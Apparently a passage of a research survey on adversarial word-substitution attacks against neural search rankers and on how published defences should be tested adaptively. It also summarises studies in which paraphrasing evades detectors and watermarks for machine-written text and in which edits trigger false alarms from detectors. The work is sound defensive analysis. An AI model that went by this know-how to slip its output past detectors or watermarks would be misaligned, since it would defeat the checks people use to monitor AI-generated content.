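An attacker who knows which defence a search engine uses can still replace words with synonyms, but choose the ones that the defence handles badly. Researchers' third disagreement is about how much protection would then remain. Wu and colleagues warn that better attacks may eventually break any defence that lacks a proof. Liu and colleagues, who developed invariance training, reply that certified methods are often limited in practice and may not perform well enough. Only a test in which the attacker adapts to the defence can show who is right, and the main studies of ranking defences either lack such a test or leave it unclear whether they included one.

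### Why saved attacks flatter a defence

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified. The attacker may use everything known about the defence, within the limits of the threat model, which lists what the attacker knows and may change.

The easier test is to attack an undefended reranker, save the altered documents and give them to the defended one. Take document C, the rice tin advertisement, which a single substitution can turn into 27 altered versions. The version with "lasts" fooled the original reranker, so the tester saves it. Suppose a defended reranker gives that version 0.59, which leaves C in third place. The test counts this as a win for the defence, but the defended reranker might give one of the other 26 versions 0.66, enough to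 overtake B. For any saved version d* within the budget,

f(q, d*) ≤ max over d′ in B(d, ε) of f(q, d′).

A saved attack can therefore underestimate how far an attacker could raise the page, but it can never overestimate it.

Saved attacks can also fail for trivial reasons. Chen and colleagues warn that some manipulated documents in their benchmark may no longer rise in the ranking when the same reranker runs on another machine. They mainly suspect PRADA's documents, whose score gains can be tiny. If a change of hardware can undo an attack, almost any retraining can too, whether or not it makes the reranker more robust.

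### What happened to published defences for images

Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences for image classifiers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. The designers of all nine claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model. The new attacks completely defeated six and partly defeated a seventh. The table shows some of the results as accuracy on attacked images. The rows use different image collections, so they are not comparable.

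| Defence | Designers' result | After an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse coding of pixel values | 50% | 0% |
| The same coding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving the image towards a more typical one | 46% | 9% |

All seven defences relied on making the gradient useless to attackers. The gradient is the direction of change that increases the model's error fastest, and most attacks on images follow it. The defences disrupted it, for example by adding randomness or abrupt jumps, but the images that fool the model still existed, and attacks that worked around the missing gradient found them. The two defences that held up both used adversarial training, though one had been presented as only modestly robust.

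Researchers then began to test their own defences adaptively. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked 13 recent defences, almost all of which had been tested adaptively, and reduced the accuracy of every one to substantially below its claimed level. Most were no more robust than an undefended model. The designers of 12 of the defences accepted that the attacks worked, and the designers of the other did not reply.

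The designers' own tests often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Other tests maximised a quantity that did not track whether the attack succeeded, so even a perfect search could have missed a working attack. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive testing, because no single attack would have worked against all 13 defences.

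These image results show that a defence's success against its designers' own attacks is poor evidence of robustness, but they don't prove that ranking defences would fail too. The image attackers had the model's weights and could change every pixel slightly, whereas PRADA's attacker sees only rankings and must choose from a list of synonyms. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) treats as open the question of whether defences that fail against attackers with full access also fail against adaptive attackers without it, and tests nine image defences against these weaker attackers.

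### Similar tests on text

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports attacks that bypassed ten detectors of adversarial images, and it separates attackers by what they know. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector, while a perfect-knowledge attacker has access to it and looks for inputs that fool both the classifier and the detector. A detector that stops only zero-knowledge attackers no longer protects the classifier once attackers learn about it.

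Detectors of machine-written text resemble detectors of manipulated rankings in that both often use a RoBERTa classifier. *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts* (2023) describes a paraphrasing attack that cut the share of machine-written texts caught by OpenAI's RoBERTa detector from 100% to about 80%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The attack also lowered the accuracy of a detector that looks for a watermark, a statistical pattern hidden in the choice of words, from 97% to 80%. If the ranking detector's catch rate fell by the same 20 points, from 96.8% to 76.8%, about seven times as many manipulated pages would get through. However, ranking attackers have a harder task, because the reworded page must still rank highly.

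Some attackers may prefer to cause false alarms. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) presents changes to a text that trigger a detector while the classifier still gives the right answer, so that people stop trusting the detector. Across four datasets, these changes reduced the accuracy of three detectors by 36, 39 and 61 percentage points. A simple countermeasure that uses the classifier's confidence raised detection accuracy again, to as much as 80%. In search, an attacker can't normally edit a rival's page, but could post text on the many pages that display public reviews or comments. This would be worthwhile if the detector deleted the pages it flagged.

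### What the ranking studies tested

The table summarises the attack tests in the four main studies of ranking defences.

| Defence | Attacks | Rebuilt for the defended system? | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance training | PRADA | Not stated | Any rise in rank |
| Trained detectors | PRADA, PAT, IDEM | No | Detection accuracy, MRR@10 |
| CertDR | PRADA | Not stated | Any rise, on certified queries only |
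| RobustMask | PRADA and three others | Not stated | Not defined |

**Invariance training.** Liu and colleagues do not state in the main text whether PRADA built a new surrogate for each trained reranker. They describe attacking BM25 with documents prepared against BERT as a special case, which suggests that each of the other ranking models faced its own attack. The attack's higher success rate against undefended ConvKNRM (95.1%) than against undefended BERT (92.1%) also suggests this. But neither piece of evidence shows whether BERT with invariance training faced a different attack from ordinary BERT.

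The low success rate gives some reason to doubt it. PRADA keeps a substitution only if the target then ranks the document higher. Suppose it tries 20 substitutions on a passage, and each has an independent 5% chance of lifting the passage by at least one place. The attack would succeed on 64% of passages. A success rate of 36%, the figure for ListNet training, would require a chance of only about 2% per substitution. That is possible if training worked very well, but the rate would also be low if the attack reused passages prepared against ordinary BERT.

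The training examples have a related weakness. Liu and colleagues generated the attacked passages before training, so the examples did not change as the reranker improved. The stronger of the two surviving image defences created new attacks against the current model throughout training. The weaker one trained on attacks from a previously trained model and on one-step attacks, and it penalised differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, much as invariance training does. Athalye and colleagues report 16% accuracy under attack for the weaker defence and over 70% for the stronger one at the same budget. The two methods differ in other ways, but the gap is a good reason to try generating new attacks during invariance training.

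**Detectors.** Chen and colleagues prepared one set of manipulated documents for all the detectors. None of the three attacks, as described, uses a detector's output to choose its edits, so the 99.8% accuracy on PRADA is a zero-knowledge result.

A perfect-knowledge test would count an attack as successful only if the page passes the detector and ranks highly enough. A page can't meet both conditions more often than it meets either one, so even a detector with known weaknesses makes the attacker's task harder. How much harder depends on how many versions of a page meet both conditions, which a score on a fixed set can't measure.

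A smoothed system contains two rankers: an underlying one that scores a single copy of a document, and an averaged one that combines those scores to produce the list. An attack that works on the underlying ranker may not work on the averaged one. Wu and colleagues do not state which of the two PRADA attacked in their test of CertDR. In *RobustMask*, Liu and colleagues do not say that their attacks took the averaging into account.

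The difference matters because *RobustMask* relies partly on the fragility of adversarial text. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which small random changes often undid an attack, and they expect masking to do the same. But those attacks were not designed to survive masking. An attacker who knew about it would choose changes that raise the average score over many masked copies. In the image study, the random resizing defence had been tested only against attacks on a few fixed random patterns. Its designers had called a broader attack "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues ran it, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

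They also list warning signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reasons. One is that a larger budget doesn't make it more successful. With no limit, every attack should succeed, because the attacker could copy the text of the top result. With a budget of 5%, all four attacks in *RobustMask* failed at K = 10 against the retriever BGE with 90% masking. Repeating the test with budgets of 10%, 20% and 50% would help show whether the attacks were too weak or the masked retriever is robust.

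### What a certificate guarantees against an informed attacker

Knowing the defence does not help an attacker defeat a valid certificate if the attacker keeps to the synonym list. Athalye and colleagues therefore left two defences with proofs out of their re-evaluation, which covered defences supported only by tests.

At K = 10, however, CertDR leaves 181 of the 200 passage queries and 194 of the 200 document queries without a guarantee. Someone who knows the defence can run the same certification procedure and concentrate on those. If attacks put an outside page into the top ten for half of the uncertified passage queries, the rate over all passage queries would be 45%, barely lower than without any certificates. (An uncertified query is not necessarily vulnerable, so the true rate could be much lower.)

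The guarantee also applies to the exact average score, which a search engine can only estimate. With the sampling formula that Wu and colleagues use, the allowance for error is 0.086 with 1,000 copies and 0.384 with 50. An engine that certified its lists with 1,000 copies but ranked with 50 to save time could still put the wrong page in the top ten by chance.

For most queries, then, CertDR has to rely on measured robustness, as trained rerankers and detectors do. RobustMask has to rely on it for every query until someone computes certificates with a corrected theorem. A fair comparison therefore has to test all the defences against adaptive attacks.

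### A common test

Text classification offers a model for comparing defences. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers with various defences against word substitution and compared how they behaved under representative attacks. The ranking studies lack such a common basis because they used different rerankers and different numbers of test queries, from 43 with relevance labels in *RobustMask* to 3,489 in the detection benchmark.

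A shared test would add each defence in turn to the same reranker, with the same candidates and queries. Every attacker would have the same synonym list and could change at most 20 words. A thousand queries would be a reasonable number. If attacks reach the top ten for 10% of queries, the 95% margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points with 1,000 queries and 4.2 with 200.

Athalye and colleagues argue that a test should at least let the attacker know the model's design and training method and send it queries. They see no point in limiting the attacker's computation, because slowing attacks down does not make the model more robust. But a real attacker needs time for every trial on a live search engine. The test could therefore leave work on the surrogate unlimited and limit only queries to the defended system, for instance to 100, 1,000 and 10,000 per page. *Beware the Black-Box* likewise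 measures how well each defence works as the attacker becomes stronger.

For each defence, the testers would train a new surrogate on the rankings of the complete system, including any detector or averaging. They would then run several attacks and count a page as vulnerable if any of them succeeds:

vulnerable share = average over pages of [ max over attacks a of 1{a succeeds on the page} ].

Athalye and colleagues recommend counting this way because it can give a much higher figure than the success rate of the best single attack. If three attacks each succeed on a different 30% of pages, that rate is 30%, but 90% of the pages are vulnerable. The set should include the old saved documents, so that the adaptive result can't look better for the defence than the fixed one.

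The results should include how many pages enter the top ten as well as how many rise at all. If one defence lets 40% of attacked pages rise but only 1% reach the top ten, and another lets 20% rise and 10% reach the top ten, the second has the lower attack success rate, but users would be better off with the first. CertDR's results should cover all queries, not just the certified ones. For detectors, testers should compare the filtered list after the attack with the filtered list before it. Otherwise a page could appear to rise only because the filter had wrongly removed an honest page above it.

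The common test should also apply harmless rewording to honest pages and count how many the system removes or demotes. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill, 2026) examined nine detectors of machine-written text and found that earlier studies usually altered only the machine-written half of the data. Some detectors seemed to improve under attack, but the gains disappeared when Shill made the same changes to human writing. Inserting invisible characters, for example, made detectors flag up to 98% of human documents, because the detectors were reacting to the edit rather than to who wrote the text. A detector trained on PRADA could make the same mistake with an honest author who chooses an unusual synonym.

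Such a test would be computationally feasible. Attacking nine pages for each of 1,000 queries, with 1,000 trial versions per page, takes nine million passes through an ordinary reranker, or two and a half hours at 1,000 passes a second. Smoothing with 50 copies increases this to 450 million passes, or about five days.

### Combining defences

A search engine could combine two defences by removing suspicious pages at indexing and ranking the rest with an invariance-trained reranker. If PRADA raises 36.1% of pages and the detector misses 3.2% of manipulated ones, about 1.2% of attacks would get past both. This estimate assumes that the defences fail independently and that the attacker ignores the detector, but an informed attacker would look for a version of the page that gets past both.

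*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that combinations of detectors and other defences for images were not much more robust to attack than their individual parts, even when those parts seemed to complement each other. Attacks also often carried over from one detector to another.

Adding a second defence can weaken the first. The coarse pixel coding with adversarial training reached 30% accuracy under an adaptive attack, while adversarial training alone reached 47%. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in many other combinations. They explain that if the attack used in training often fails against the combined system, the model learns little from it and does not resist stronger attacks. Tamber and colleagues found a mild example in ranking, where their combination of four training methods slowed gradient-based attacks less than the best of the four did alone.

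Filtering before ranking doesn't change how the reranker learns, so it doesn't make the reranker easier to fool. The filter can still do harm by removing honest pages, which lets others move up. Engineers could also use an invariance-trained reranker inside CertDR, since Wu and colleagues' proof holds however the underlying ranker was trained. If invariance training widened the gaps between averaged scores, CertDR would certify more queries. If it only made the scores less sensitive to synonyms, the certified rate might not change, because the proof doesn't take that sensitivity into account.

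If an engine combines a detector with a certificate, it would have to include the pages the detector removed when it computes the certificate. Otherwise, a synonym substitution might change the detector's verdict on a removed page and bring it back with a score high enough for the top ten. The engine would have to check that no removed page could reach the score at rank K, so a single removed page with a high score would block the certificate for that query.
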